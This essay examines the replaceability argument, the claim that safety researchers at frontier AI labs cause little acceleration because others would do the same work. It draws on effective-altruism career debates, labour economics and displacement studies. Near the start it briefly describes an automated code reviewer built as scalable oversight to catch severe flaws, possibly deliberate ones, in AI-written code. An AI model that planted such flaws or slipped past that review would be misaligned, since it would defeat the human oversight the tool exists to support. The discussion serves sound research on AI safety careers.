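# Replaceability and the acceleration caused by safety researchers at AI labs

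## The claim that someone else would have done it

Replaceability is the degree to which other people would have produced the same effect if a given person had not acted. The idea comes from the ethics of career choice and is now used in arguments about safety researchers at frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general AI models. These researchers try to make AI less dangerous, but some of their work also makes AI more capable or more useful, and so may speed up the development of the technology they worry about. A common reply is that this side effect hardly counts because somebody else would have done the same work anyway.

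OpenAI's automated code reviewer is an example of one project producing both safety and usefulness. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, published on the company's alignment blog, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) started from the safety problem that AI systems write more code than people can check, and that some of it may contain severe flaws, whether accidental or deliberate. They trained a model to review proposed changes, let it read the whole codebase and run the code, and tuned it to raise few false alarms. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) presented the project as scalable oversight, which aims to make human checking keep pace with AI output.

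The reviewer is also a product that customers can switch on for their own code. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) a day from outside OpenAI. Inside the company, it reviews every pull request, and authors change their code after 52.7% of its comments. Trębacz and colleagues credit it with protecting valuable experiments and catching faults that would have delayed launches.

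Capabilities work is work that makes AI systems more able or more useful, whatever the motive, so the reviewer counts as both capabilities work and safety work. Spillover is the gain in capabilities that safety work produces as a by-product. Acceleration is how much earlier, in days or weeks, a given level of AI arrives because of some action. A tool that makes a coding product more attractive and saves OpenAI's own engineers from serious mistakes probably causes some acceleration, but the amount is far harder to estimate.

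### Why an earlier arrival might be bad

The worry is that if dangerous systems arrive sooner, people will have had less time to learn how to control them, secure them against theft and write rules for them. By 2026 this worry was widely shared in the industry. In July, staff at the largest AI companies asked the US government to slow development so that safety measures could catch up, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). In September, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

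Anthropic then delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That gives a rough sense of scale, though a six-week delay at one company need not delay the whole field by six weeks.

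Some people dispute that later is better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might prevent most of those deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) first compares launching at once with never launching. Suppose people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, roughly what they could expect if their death rate stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it still raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

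A researcher who moves the date by a few days does not face that choice, so Bostrom's later models are more relevant. In them, risk falls as safety work advances, and the best delay is usually a few years at most, or longer if the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. As a crude estimate, if superintelligence would prevent all the deaths in the daily figure, and only people alive today count, a day's delay reduces expected deaths when it cuts the chance of killing everyone by more than about 1 in 50,000. For a year's delay, the threshold is roughly three-quarters of a percentage point. The main disagreement is over whether a year of delay would reduce the risk by that much. Bostrom also leaves future generations out of the calculation, and notes that on views which include them, very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk.

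The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours would prefer slower AI progress, all else equal, but it has suggested two ways that faster progress might make AI safer. Speed could keep less cautious projects from entering the field, and progress that came later might be more abrupt because computing power would have kept growing in the meantime. Remmelt Ellen quotes and rejects both suggestions in the discussion under *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024). Ellen asks whether OpenAI's speed with ChatGPT stopped Google from starting new AI projects, and how computing power would keep growing if AI companies were not buying it.

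The replaceability argument concerns the size of the acceleration, so it can be assessed without deciding whether acceleration is good or bad. If others would have done the same work at the same time, a researcher who thinks faster AI saves lives deserves no more credit for the acceleration than a researcher who worries about it deserves blame.

### The argument in four steps

The 2023 post *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* puts the argument in a sentence in order to attack it: work that pushes capabilities matters little if others are likely to do the same or similar work soon afterwards. Spelled out, it runs:

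1. What matters about an action is its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if the person acts and what would have happened otherwise.
2. Without this researcher, others would have made nearly the same contribution to capabilities at nearly the same time.
3. So the acceleration this researcher causes is close to zero.
4. So anyone working out the value of the researcher's work can leave the acceleration out.

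Premise 1 is a moral claim, and no fact about AI companies could prove it. The philosopher Jonathan Glover defended it in 1975, with examples including someone offered a job in a chemical weapons laboratory that another applicant would otherwise take. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises his view as follows: only consequences bear on whether an act is wrong, so an act that truly makes no difference is not wrong. Anyone who thinks it can be wrong to do a harmful thing that would have happened anyway will reject the argument at this premise.

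Premise 2 is empirical, and most of the evidence bears on it, but it is a claim about a counterfactual, which nobody can observe. It holds only if someone else would have done the work, done about as much of it, and done it at about the same time. A rival team that would have built an equally good code reviewer eighteen months later meets the first two conditions but not the third.

The step to premise 3 is mostly a matter of definition, since acceleration is already a counterfactual quantity. In the discussion under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a researcher who had worked on alignment at DeepMind proposed measuring it by how long the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress. On that measure, a technique worth two days of the field's progress brings later systems forward by two days. If another team would have found it a month later, the two-day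 lead lasts for a month and then disappears. The post argues that small early gains compound into large ones. The researcher replied that if progress is exponential, as the post's graph assumes, small early gains do not compound into large changes in the arrival date. This might not hold for other growth curves.

Premise 4 is a judgement about what to count, and "close to zero" does not establish it, because whether an effect is close to zero depends on what it is compared with. A day's acceleration is tiny compared with the whole history of AI, but it may not be tiny compared with the good that one researcher does in a year. Glover called a related mistake a size illusion. A donor who reasons that a gift will make no significant difference to a famine is usually right, but the gift may still make a significant difference to someone by saving their life.

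In the same exchange, the DeepMind researcher pointed out that the argument is only that a harm is small. Nobody could reasonably use it to recommend working on capabilities for their own sake. Justifying a safety job also requires some reason to think that the safety work does good that would not otherwise have happened.

### A person, a result or a company

"Someone else would have done it" can mean that another person would have filled the job, that another team would have found the result, or that another company would have built the system. People switch between these meanings, and the evidence for each is different.

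The first question is whether OpenAI would have hired somebody else if one of the engineers behind the code reviewer had turned it down, and whether that hire would have come from similar work. The answer depends on how many suitable people want such jobs and on how employers respond when one of them declines. Economists describe both with the elasticities of labour supply and demand.

A result can be replaceable even if the lab could not have replaced the researchers who produced it. For example, OpenAI's team might have been irreplaceable to OpenAI while a competitor was a month from shipping the same tool. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model with a reward learned from people's judgements of its outputs. Christiano argued that as RLHF grew more important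 it also became "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it". Whether that is true depends on how obvious the idea was, how many teams were near it and how much money they stood to make, not on who else applied for a particular job.

A whole company's replaceability depends on whether rivals would have reached the same level of AI without it. The case for Anthropic includes a related idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that where a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously. For example, it matters whether a developer adds safeguards against misuse and whether it will hold back a model when something looks wrong. But the existence of several capable companies today does not show that each of them had no effect on the pace, because any of them may have spurred the others on.

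Whether an employee is replaceable is a separate question from whether the company speeds up the field. A company might have enough applicants to fill every post twice over, so that each employee could truthfully say "they would have hired someone else", and still have brought the whole field forward by a year.

### From charity work to AI labs

The philosopher William MacAskill (2013) used the argument in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* to compare ways of doing good. He imagines a graduate, Sophie, who can work as a doctor for a charity on $50,000 a year or take a job paying $150,000 and donate two-thirds of her salary. As a charity worker she would save ten lives a week. But charity jobs are competitive, so if she declined, the charity would hire someone slightly less good, who might save nine. Sophie would therefore save only one additional life a week by taking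 the charity job. Someone else would take the higher-paid job if she declined it, too, but that person would probably give away little of the salary, so most of her donations would not otherwise be made.

The calculation subtracts the replacement's effect from the worker's, and it applies equally well to harms. On this view, if Sophie's job did ten units of damage a week and her replacement would have done nine, she would be responsible for one. MacAskill applied the calculation to harms in the same paper, where he defended taking morally controversial careers in order to donate the earnings.

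This answer depends on how much good the replacement would have done, though, and the figure of nine lives is only an illustration. A page later, when MacAskill estimates the overall advantage of giving over charity work, he assumes that half of the benefit of the charity job would have happened anyway, not nine-tenths. That change makes Sophie's difference five times as large. In a footnote, he concedes that real replacement can be considerably more complicated but sets the complications aside as irrelevant to the philosophical point, although they are most of what matters to someone deciding whether to take a particular job.

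In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, published in July 2015, Benjamin Todd, who had founded 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, withdrew the simple version of the argument, in which a worker's direct effect on the world is close to zero. He still thought the basic argument was good and that it supported earning money to give away. But he warned that people misused it in two ways. Some ignored direct impact, passing over a valuable job because another person would do it. Others were "ignoring direct harm", taking a job that might do damage because they reasoned that the damage would have happened anyway. Todd wrote that the argument shows only that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller, and that even half of a large harm is large.

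Todd gave three reasons why the discount is hard to know. The employer may be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary, so the job would go undone. The candidate who gets the offer is usually the employer's first choice and may be much better than the next. And the person who would have taken the job does something else, which has its own effects. He also questioned the moral premise, since it is still wrong to shoot someone just before a hitman would have. The post ended with an apology. Todd was concerned that the argument might have put some people off jobs at high-impact organisations, and he listed among 80,000 Hours' mistakes that it had sometimes used the simple version as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs.

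Ellen argues in a post that safety research at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic does more harm than good, partly because techniques for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn them into products. One commenter still answered with the simple replaceability argument: "If you don't take that job, someone less qualified will." The commenter added that the replacement will on average be both less skilled and less concerned about safety, and that any safety-washing (making a company look more careful than it is) would continue, only a little less effectively. The commenter thought even capabilities jobs at the major labs were probably worth taking, because someone else would do the work "just about as well" without caring about the dangers.

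The comment assumes that the next candidate for the safety job would be noticeably less skilled, so it matters who gets the post, while the next candidate for the capabilities job would be just as good, so taking that job makes no difference. Both could be true, since the two jobs draw different applicants. But both are hard to defend when the same work advances safety and capabilities, as with OpenAI's code reviewer. Much of the skill that makes someone better than the next candidate at building a reliable reviewer also makes the product better. A researcher who claims to be hard to replace on the safety side therefore has to explain why the spillover into capabilities would have been just as large without them.

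Ellen, answering a similar question in the same discussion, accepted that other people would fill the posts and said it would be better if the labs had less talented people. Ellen also objected to treating the matter as one person's decision. If the organisations that send idealistic applicants to AI companies stopped and explained why, a whole community might come to see the work as something to restrict. Comparing each applicant only with their replacement leaves out this effect.

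## What changes when one person takes a job

When a researcher joins OpenAI, the company does not necessarily end up with one more researcher than it would otherwise have had. It might have hired another candidate, who now has to work somewhere else. The effect of the researcher taking the job therefore includes any change in where other people work.

Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who argued that others would have developed RLHF anyway, wrote a series of analyses of what changes when one person takes a job, each meant to be less naive than the last. He was unsure whether the later ones were right and hoped that people who knew more economics would improve on them. In a comment on Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Benjamin Todd called Christiano's analysis the best attempt he knew of to model the question.

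### From one worker to a labour market

The simplest analysis counts only the direct effect of doing the job. On that view, a researcher who improves OpenAI's code reviewer is responsible for the whole improvement.

Simple replacement, at the other extreme, counts only what the worker would do differently from the substitute, as in MacAskill's example of Sophie. 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect* applied the same reasoning to investment banking. It noted that the candidate who lost out would then displace someone else, and so on down a chain, but said these effects were small because banking was so competitive.

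When one more person is willing to do a kind of work, the number of jobs usually changes, whereas under simple replacement it would stay the same. The extra person pushes pay down very slightly. Employers hire a little more at the lower pay, and some other workers leave for jobs they now prefer. The total number of people doing that work therefore rises, but by less than one.

### How many jobs one entrant adds

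At MacAskill and Todd's request, Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan looked in 2014 at what mainstream economics implies about that fraction. According to 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, it lies between zero and one and depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of labour supply is the percentage change in the labour workers offer when pay changes by one per cent. The elasticity of labour demand is the corresponding percentage change in the labour employers want, taken as a positive number.

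Suppose 1,000 people work in a market and another person arrives who will accept any likely wage. Let *s* be the supply elasticity, *d* the demand elasticity and *p* the proportion by which pay falls.

- Employers create *d* × *p* × 1,000 new jobs.
- Other workers give up *s* × *p* × 1,000 jobs.
- The entrant fills one job, which must be either new or given up by someone else, so the two amounts add up to one.

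It follows that *p* = 1 / (1,000 × (*s* + *d*)). Putting this back into the expression for new jobs gives the share of a job that the entrant adds:

*f* = *d* / (*s* + *d*)

The 1,000 cancels out, so the answer is the same for a market of any size.

If the supply elasticity is 2 and the demand elasticity is 1, pay falls by one part in 3,000, or $100 on a salary of $300,000. The entrant adds one third of a job, and other workers give up two-thirds of a job. If the supply elasticity is 0.5 and the demand elasticity is 2, the entrant adds 0.8 of a job and other workers give up 0.2. An entrant therefore adds most where employers respond strongly to pay and workers respond weakly.

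Economists have long used this reasoning to study immigration. In the simplest version of the model in *The Effects of Immigration on the Labor Market Outcomes of Natives* (Altonji and Card, 1989), wages fall by the percentage increase in labour divided by the sum of the elasticities of labour supply and demand. Existing workers then reduce the labour they offer by the supply elasticity times that wage cut. The paper also allows for newcomers who create demand for labour by buying things. In the extreme case, where a city consumes everything it produces and the newcomers have the same mix of skills as the residents, employment grows in full proportion and wages do not fall. A researcher could also create demand for labour by opening a line of work that the lab then hires more people to pursue. The formula leaves this out, so it may understate what an unusually productive researcher adds.

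The fraction must be an average over possible outcomes, since no lab can create a third of a job. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan imagines an entrant whose arrival lowers the market wage from $15.01 an hour to $15.00. If there is a 50% chance that the lower wage leads an employer to hire one more person, the expected increase is half a job. Real employers do not react to a penny, but if 1,000 entrants would change how many people they hire, some of those entrants must cause an employer to change its plans, and on average each is responsible for a thousandth of the total change. Christiano also accepts that pay and hiring adjust slowly and inconsistently, but expects the model to hold on average over many decisions and a long time.

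### What the fraction might be

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's article for 80,000 Hours tentatively estimates how many jobs one entrant adds in several careers. Bankers and consultants have skills that transfer easily to other industries, so supply is elastic and an entrant probably adds less than half a job. People who work for charities often care a great deal about doing so, and few leave over a small pay cut, so an entrant there might add between half a job and one job. The estimate for qualified doctors in the UK is about 0.5, close to an earlier estimate of 0.6. In the comments under Kuhn's post, Todd put the usual range at 0.2 to 0.8.

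Safety jobs at AI labs may be more like charity jobs than banking jobs in this respect. Many applicants specifically want to do safety work and would look for another safety job if they were turned down. If so, a safety researcher adds more labour to their field than a capabilities engineer at the same lab, because the other applicants for the engineer's job could be content to work in finance. More of the safety researcher's work would then not have been done otherwise, including the part that improves products, which weakens the claim that this spillover would have happened anyway.

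Measured elasticities do not narrow the range much. For nurses, 80,000 Hours cites one study that put the elasticity of supply to a single hospital between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one that put it at 0.1. With a demand elasticity of 1, a nurse who takes a job would add about 0.2 of a job under the highest of these estimates and 0.9 under the lowest. Nobody has comparable estimates for every labour market a job-seeker might enter, and O'Keeffe-O'Donovan recommends an informed guess based on how the industry works.

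Direct evidence on displacement varies just as much. *Labor Supply Shocks, Native Wages, and the Adjustment of Local Employment* (Dustmann, Schönberg and Stuhler, 2016) studied a German policy that suddenly let Czech workers commute to jobs in border towns. Three years later, each rise of one percentage point in the Czech share of employment had reduced local employment of Germans by about 0.9% and their wages by about 0.13%. So for every ten Czech workers, roughly nine fewer Germans had local jobs, and total local employment rose by about one job. Most of the fall in German employment came from employers hiring fewer Germans, not from existing staff leaving. Similarly, someone who joins an AI lab is more likely to displace another applicant than a current employee.

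The Czech commuters were an unusual case, though, because they spent their wages at home, arrived all at once, and may have seemed to employers a temporary supply of labour that did not justify new investment. Skilled workers hired by growing companies could have a very different effect. *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (Mahajan, Morales and colleagues, 2025) compared US firms that won and lost the 2007 lottery for H-1B visas, which let companies hire highly educated foreign workers. The winners hired more college-educated immigrants, grew larger and were more likely to survive. ITIF (2024), a technology-policy think tank, reported that the same research found limited evidence of any effect on the firms' employment of native-born workers, and that pay rose by 4 to 5% for young college-educated staff at winning firms. The extra workers seem to have added to the workforce instead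 of replacing others. But earlier research on H-1B visas, cited by Dustmann and colleagues, found that extra visa workers did crowd out other employees at the same firm. The evidence therefore does not settle whether the fraction is near zero or near one, even for skilled staff at a single company.

### Fixed posts and scarce specialists

The formula assumes that pay can move and that employers can create jobs in response. Neither happens where the number of posts is fixed. The UK offers a roughly fixed number of training places for doctors and barristers each year, so one more good applicant changes who trains but not how many. A binding minimum wage has a similar effect, because pay cannot fall and an extra worker only adds to the number of people looking for work. If a lab had the budget for six new safety researchers and already had more than enough suitable applicants, another applicant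 would not make the team larger.

A near-fixed number of posts also helps to explain what happened to American mathematics after the Soviet Union collapsed. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, about 30% of them to the United States. Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* found that the newcomers displaced many of the Americans whose research overlapped most with theirs. According to a summary by NBER (2012), the economics research organisation that issued the paper, those Americans became much more likely to change institutions, sometimes for a worse one, and many stopped publishing early. The newcomers' papers largely filled the gap, and total output did not rise substantially. But mathematicians were competing for journal space as well as research jobs, and a limit on published papers would hold down measured output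 even if more people were doing mathematics. An AI lab does not face that limit when an extra researcher improves its model.

At the other extreme, some posts are so specialised that the employer cannot find enough people to fill them. The charity evaluator GiveWell had said that it struggled to find staff who met its criteria. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan concluded that somebody who took a job there would raise its headcount by nearly one, though such cases were probably rare among entry-level jobs. Specialisation does not always have this effect, however. The same article suggests that demand for highly skilled labour is usually inelastic, because employers cannot easily replace it with anything else, and in an ordinary market inelastic demand makes the added share small. Unfilled vacancies push the share towards one, so the effect of taking a job at a frontier lab depends heavily on whether the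 lab has them. The evidence on these labs' pay and hiring is mixed.

Frontier AI also has few employers. A large employer with few rivals may have to raise everyone's pay to attract one more recruit, so it hires fewer people than it would in a competitive market. If supply and demand are straight lines, a worker who enters the field adds fewer jobs in such a market than in a competitive one, although O'Keeffe-O'Donovan expected slightly more. If the lines are equally steep, the worker adds half a job under competition but only a third of a job when a single employer sets pay, because that employer takes more of the benefit as lower wages. With several labs bidding for the same people, the figure would probably fall between the two.

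### Threshold hiring

Ben Kuhn, a blogger with experience in software and finance, objected that many firms fit neither simple replacement nor the usual market model. They practise threshold hiring, which means hiring everyone who meets a standard instead of filling a fixed number of posts. His example was Jane Street, a trading firm popular with people who planned to give away much of their salary. The firm was expanding as fast as it could find people able to do the work, so taking a job there displaced nobody and turning one down left the firm with one fewer employee. In the formula, this is infinitely elastic demand, which makes the added share one.

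An economist might reply that such a firm should raise pay until it has all the staff it wants. Kuhn answered that technical talent might be so scarce that even a large rise in pay would attract few more people, and that firms with high profit margins can stay inefficient for a long time. Kuhn also argued that a job-seeker has to respond to what the firm does, even if that is irrational.

Christiano answered in the comments by asking how the firm had set its threshold. A firm wants to hire anyone who will make it money. As more capable people enter its industry, the best opportunities get used up and the next recruit is worth less, so the threshold rises. It falls again when people leave. Recruiters would never notice the change, because they would still be hiring everyone who met the threshold. Christiano therefore thought that threshold hiring is often what the ordinary market model looks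 like from inside a firm, and that the long-run effect of one more worker is much closer to the formula than to a whole job.

Suppose 100 extra people clear a lab's hiring bar and the lab hires them all. The next year, its managers have less work for new staff, so they raise the bar, which excludes 50 people they would otherwise have hired. Each of the 100 has then added half a job on average, although the lab never rejected anyone because of any particular one of them.

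Kuhn also thought hiring was too opaque for anyone to work out most counterfactuals, so people should be wary of claiming to be replaceable. Christiano agreed that the opacity was a reason to distrust the obvious model, but did not think it gave special support to the assumption that one more person taking a job means one more person doing it. Without better information, Christiano would rely on the economics.

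Christiano's reply is convincing about the long run, but acceleration depends on timing. If a lab takes a year or two to adjust its hiring standards, each new researcher raises the number of filled jobs by one until it does. In a field where competitors are only a few months apart, much of the effect on progress may come before the standards change.

### How good the replacement is

So far every worker has been equally productive. Let *q* be what the entrant produces and *q′* what the displaced worker would have produced. The entrant adds a share *f* of a job and so displaces a share 1 − *f*. The net gain is:

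*q* − (1 − *f*)*q′*

If an entrant is 20% better than the person displaced (*q* = 1.2 and *q′* = 1), and each entrant adds a third of a job to the market, the net gain is 1.2 − (2/3 × 1), or about 0.53. Counting only the direct effect would give 1.2, and simple replacement would give 0.2. Of the 0.53, 0.2 comes from the entrant's greater ability and 0.33 from the extra labour.

The same calculation applies to capabilities. Some safety researchers expect to advance capabilities less than their replacement would, perhaps because they would steer projects away from work that mainly improves the product. With *f* at one third, they reduce total capabilities progress only if they contribute less than two-thirds of what the replacement would have. If the replacement would have contributed 1 unit and the researcher contributes 0.9, the total still rises by about 0.23.

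The gap between *q* and *q′* depends on how ability varies among applicants. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated applicant pools of different sizes. When ability followed a normal distribution, like height, the gap between the best two applicants shrank as the pool grew, levelling out at about 0.3 standard deviations. When it followed a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are far better than everyone else, as with academic citations, the gap grew with the number of applicants, so the top candidate for a highly competitive post could be very hard to replace. The author was unsure which distribution describes real jobs. Some evidence pointed to a normal distribution even for complex work such as medicine, though research might be more uneven. Employers also misjudge applicants, and adding these errors to the model shrank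 the gaps.

The number of people hired also matters. An organisation choosing ten people told 80,000 Hours that it could hardly tell candidates near the cut-off apart, as the simulation predicts. Even with the log-normal distribution, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. Someone who barely gets into a large intake is therefore about as good as the person who just misses out, but that does not make their effect negligible. If each would produce one unit of work and the entrant adds a third of a job, the gain is a third of a unit.

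### Where the displaced candidate goes

In practice, a displaced worker takes another job, perhaps displacing someone there, who moves on in turn. The calculation so far leaves out these later moves. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, named this chain the Iteration Effect and used it to criticise the Simple Analysis, which compares a worker only with their immediate replacement. Todd's Sophisticated Analysis adds up the consequences of every step in the chain.

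Suppose the entrant, who produces 1.2, takes a job at OpenAI that would otherwise have gone to someone who would have produced 1. That runner-up goes to Google DeepMind instead, in place of someone who would have produced 0.9. The third person joins Anthropic in place of someone who would have produced 0.8, and who now leaves AI for other software work. OpenAI gains 0.2 and the other two labs gain 0.1 each, for a total of 0.4. The output of the two people in the middle cancels out, so the total equals the entrant's output minus that of the person who left the industry, or 1.2 − 0.8. This assumes each person is equally productive at every lab.

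If Anthropic creates an extra post instead, nobody leaves and the industry gains the full 1.2. The earlier formula covers both outcomes if *f* is the chance that the chain ends in a new job and *q′* is the output of the person who would otherwise leave the industry. With a one-in-three chance of a new job, the expected gain is 1.2 − (2/3 × 0.8), or about 0.67. This is more than the 0.53 calculated from the runner-up's output, because the person who drops out at the end of a chain is usually weaker than the runner-up for the original post.

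How much labour an entrant adds depends on where the market boundary is drawn. To OpenAI, a candidate who turns down an offer may look completely replaceable, since rival labs are full of people who could do the work. The supply of labour to one lab is very elastic because researchers can move between labs without changing profession. If that supply elasticity is 10 and the lab's demand elasticity is 1, an entrant adds only about 0.09 of a job there. But most of the people the entrant keeps out of the lab may go to its competitors, so the industry loses little labour. With demand elasticity still at 1, the supply elasticity for all frontier developers together might be 2, which gives a third of a job. For everyone with machine-learning skills it might be 0.5, which gives two-thirds. These values are only illustrations, but supply normally becomes less elastic as the boundary widens, because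 workers have fewer places to go outside it.

In the German border towns, Dustmann and colleagues found that about a third of the fall in local German employment came from movement to and from jobs in other areas. If the people who worked elsewhere displaced nobody there, the ten Czech workers reduced German employment by nine jobs locally but only about six nationally. Total employment would then have risen by one job locally and about four nationally.

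The right boundary depends on what someone is worried about. If they fear that one company will pull ahead, the relevant group is that company's staff. Acceleration of the whole field depends on everyone who contributes to frontier progress, so the fact that a researcher's own lab had other good applicants is not enough to show that the researcher has little effect on the field's pace.

The effect also depends on what the researcher would otherwise do. Someone choosing between OpenAI and Google DeepMind will add to the industry's labour either way, and the choice mainly affects which lab gets the better worker. Someone choosing between OpenAI and a university or government institute may add to that labour only by joining OpenAI. Even then, someone else fills the job they turn down, and they displace another candidate from the job they take, so the comparison has to include both chains of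 replacement.

Christiano doubted that anyone could trace such chains in practice, because each step has a small effect on pay and the sum of many steps is unpredictable. Christiano suggested assuming instead that the economy uses labour about as efficiently after a new worker arrives as it did before. Whatever job the worker takes, the final effect is then roughly as if they had taken up the most productive work that nobody was yet doing. Christiano then revised "most productive" to "most rewarded", because governments and philanthropists pay for some work that the market would not. Since people are not interchangeable, the comparison has to be with other work that uses the same skills.

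When a machine-learning engineer takes a safety job, the person with similar skills who would otherwise have filled it is free to do whatever pays best, which may well be capabilities work. Refusing a capabilities job does not keep machine-learning labour out of capabilities work either, if the engineer takes another machine-learning job and displaces someone who fills the one they refused. Switching to work that uses different skills would help only if other people were not already moving freely between the two kinds of work, because their moves would otherwise cancel out the switch.

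### What workers as a group are willing to do

That argument assumes that only pay guides workers between jobs. Christiano drops this assumption in his last analysis. Workers also differ in what they value, and some will accept less money for work they think does good or refuse well-paid work they think does harm. Choosing a job this way slightly changes what the workforce is willing to do, and therefore which work gets done. Workers would end up in the jobs that produce the most economic value if everyone cared only about pay, and in the jobs that do the most good directly if everyone cared only about doing good. Real labour markets are somewhere in between, and each person who gives weight to doing good moves them slightly towards the second case.

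An engineer who will not do capabilities work at the going rate makes that work slightly more expensive for labs to staff, which restores some of the effect that the long chain of replacements seemed to remove. The effect is larger if the engineer's values are unusual enough. Somebody who takes a badly paid safety post that no other qualified person would consider displaces nobody, so their real effect is close to their direct one. Christiano accepted that the market analysis does not hold in such cases, unless people with different values can bargain with one another.

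The supply-and-demand formula also applies to people who leave. If 100 of a field's 1,000 workers quit for work outside it, with a supply elasticity of 2 and a demand elasticity of 1, pay rises by about 3%. The higher pay attracts around 67 other people, so the field ends up with about 33 fewer workers. The simple replacement view misses this reduction because it assumes that someone else fills each of the 100 posts.

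Remmelt Ellen's complaint about one-person comparisons is therefore a good objection to simple replacement, but a weaker one to the market model, which gives each person who leaves credit for a third of a job. However, the formula assumes everyone else's preferences are fixed, so it cannot capture the change in a whole community's attitude that Ellen hoped for.

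## How scarce talent is at frontier labs

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the elasticity of labour supply or labour demand for researchers at frontier AI labs. These elasticities determine what fraction of a job one more researcher adds on net, so any figure for that fraction is a guess from indirect evidence.

Better data on pay and hiring would not be enough on their own to estimate the elasticities of supply and demand, because many different pairs could produce the same changes. Suppose researchers' pay rises by 50% in a year and their number by 25%. If the whole change came from labs wanting more people, the supply elasticity is about 0.5. But if many students were already training in machine learning for other reasons, part of the growth would have happened without the pay rise, and the elasticity is lower. Economists often get around this problem by finding a chance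 event, such as the H-1B visa lottery, that gives some employers more workers than others for reasons unrelated to their business. Nobody seems to have done this for frontier labs.

Replaceability also depends on the time period. Training a researcher takes years, so higher pay this year mostly attracts people who already have the skills. Over a decade, it can also attract students, physicists and programmers. With a demand elasticity of 1, raising the supply elasticity from 0.3 to 2 cuts the share of a job that an entrant adds from about 0.77 to 0.33. These values are only illustrative, but someone who expects dangerous systems within two or three years should assume that researchers are harder to replace than someone who expects them in twenty years should.

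### High pay and many applicants

In June 2025, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said that Meta had offered people on his team signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's CTO, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that only a few senior people were getting such offers. These offers show how much labs value a few individuals, but very little about the typical recruit. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) treats high salaries and fast hiring as signs of a talent shortage, though the companies also have many applicants.

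Labs can have many applicants and still be short of talent. If three labs each want 20 new researchers and the same 2,000 people apply to all three, each lab receives 100 applications per post. If only 40 of the applicants can do the work, the labs can fill at most 40 of their 60 posts. They bid up pay while rejecting nearly everyone who applies, and if one of the 40 goes into another field, the labs end up with one fewer researcher. If 200 applicants can do the work, someone who declines is easy to replace. The number of applicants is the same in both cases, so a job-seeker can't use it to work out which case they are in.

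High pay is ambiguous too. A lab might pay someone a fortune because the next candidate is much worse, or because a small difference in ability is worth a lot when the researcher controls expensive resources. If a researcher decides how to use $200 million of computing power a year, and wastes 1% less of it than the next candidate would, the lab gains $2 million a year from hiring the slightly better person. The choice can therefore have a large effect even when the next person would be nearly as good, because 1% of a very large research programme could be more than an ordinary engineer contributes in total.

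Poaching is better evidence of scarcity than pay alone. Meta would have had little reason to bid for OpenAI's researchers if equally good people were available outside the industry. However, a rival's researchers also know which of its methods succeeded and which failed, and a lab might pay for that knowledge even if talent were plentiful. A move between labs doesn't add a researcher to the field, but it may speed the field up by spreading what that researcher knows.

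### When a worker dies unexpectedly

More direct evidence on replacement comes from ordinary workplaces. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) used German social security records to study about 34,000 small firms that each lost an employee to an unexpected death. The study used deaths because people often leave a firm when it is already in trouble, which makes it hard to tell what effect an ordinary departure had. To focus on sudden deaths, it included only full-time workers under 65 who had not been in hospital or had a long illness in the previous five years. It matched each worker who died with one of the same age, sex and education, with similar past pay, at a similar firm where nobody had died.

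If firms could replace people instantly and perfectly, an employee's death would change neither the number of staff nor the earnings of the remaining staff. At the first annual count after a death, about six months later on average, the affected firms had 0.34 fewer employees than the comparison firms. A year later the gap was 0.12, and after that it was too small to detect. If those two counts are typical of their years, the average firm lost a little under half a year of one person's work before its staff numbers recovered.

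Firms hired about 0.7 extra people over three years for each worker who died. They did not need a full extra hire because some of those workers would have left anyway and the firms kept slightly more of their existing staff. The assumption that firms simply replace lost workers therefore predicts headcount quite well after two years, but not in the first year. The study does not show what happened at the firms that lost workers to these jobs, so we cannot tell from it how far the total supply of labour recovered.

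Colleagues' pay rose by about 0.6% in the year after a worker died. Over five years the increases came to about €4,200 per firm, or 13% of the dead worker's annual pay. Jäger and colleagues infer that existing staff became more valuable because outsiders could not immediately take over the work. They estimate from the changes in pay, hiring and retention that replacing a worker costs a firm 65% to 278% of a year's salary. Surveys of firms usually find hiring and training costs of about a month's pay. The higher estimates include costs that surveys miss, such as the time a newcomer takes to learn the job, but they depend heavily on the economic model's assumptions.

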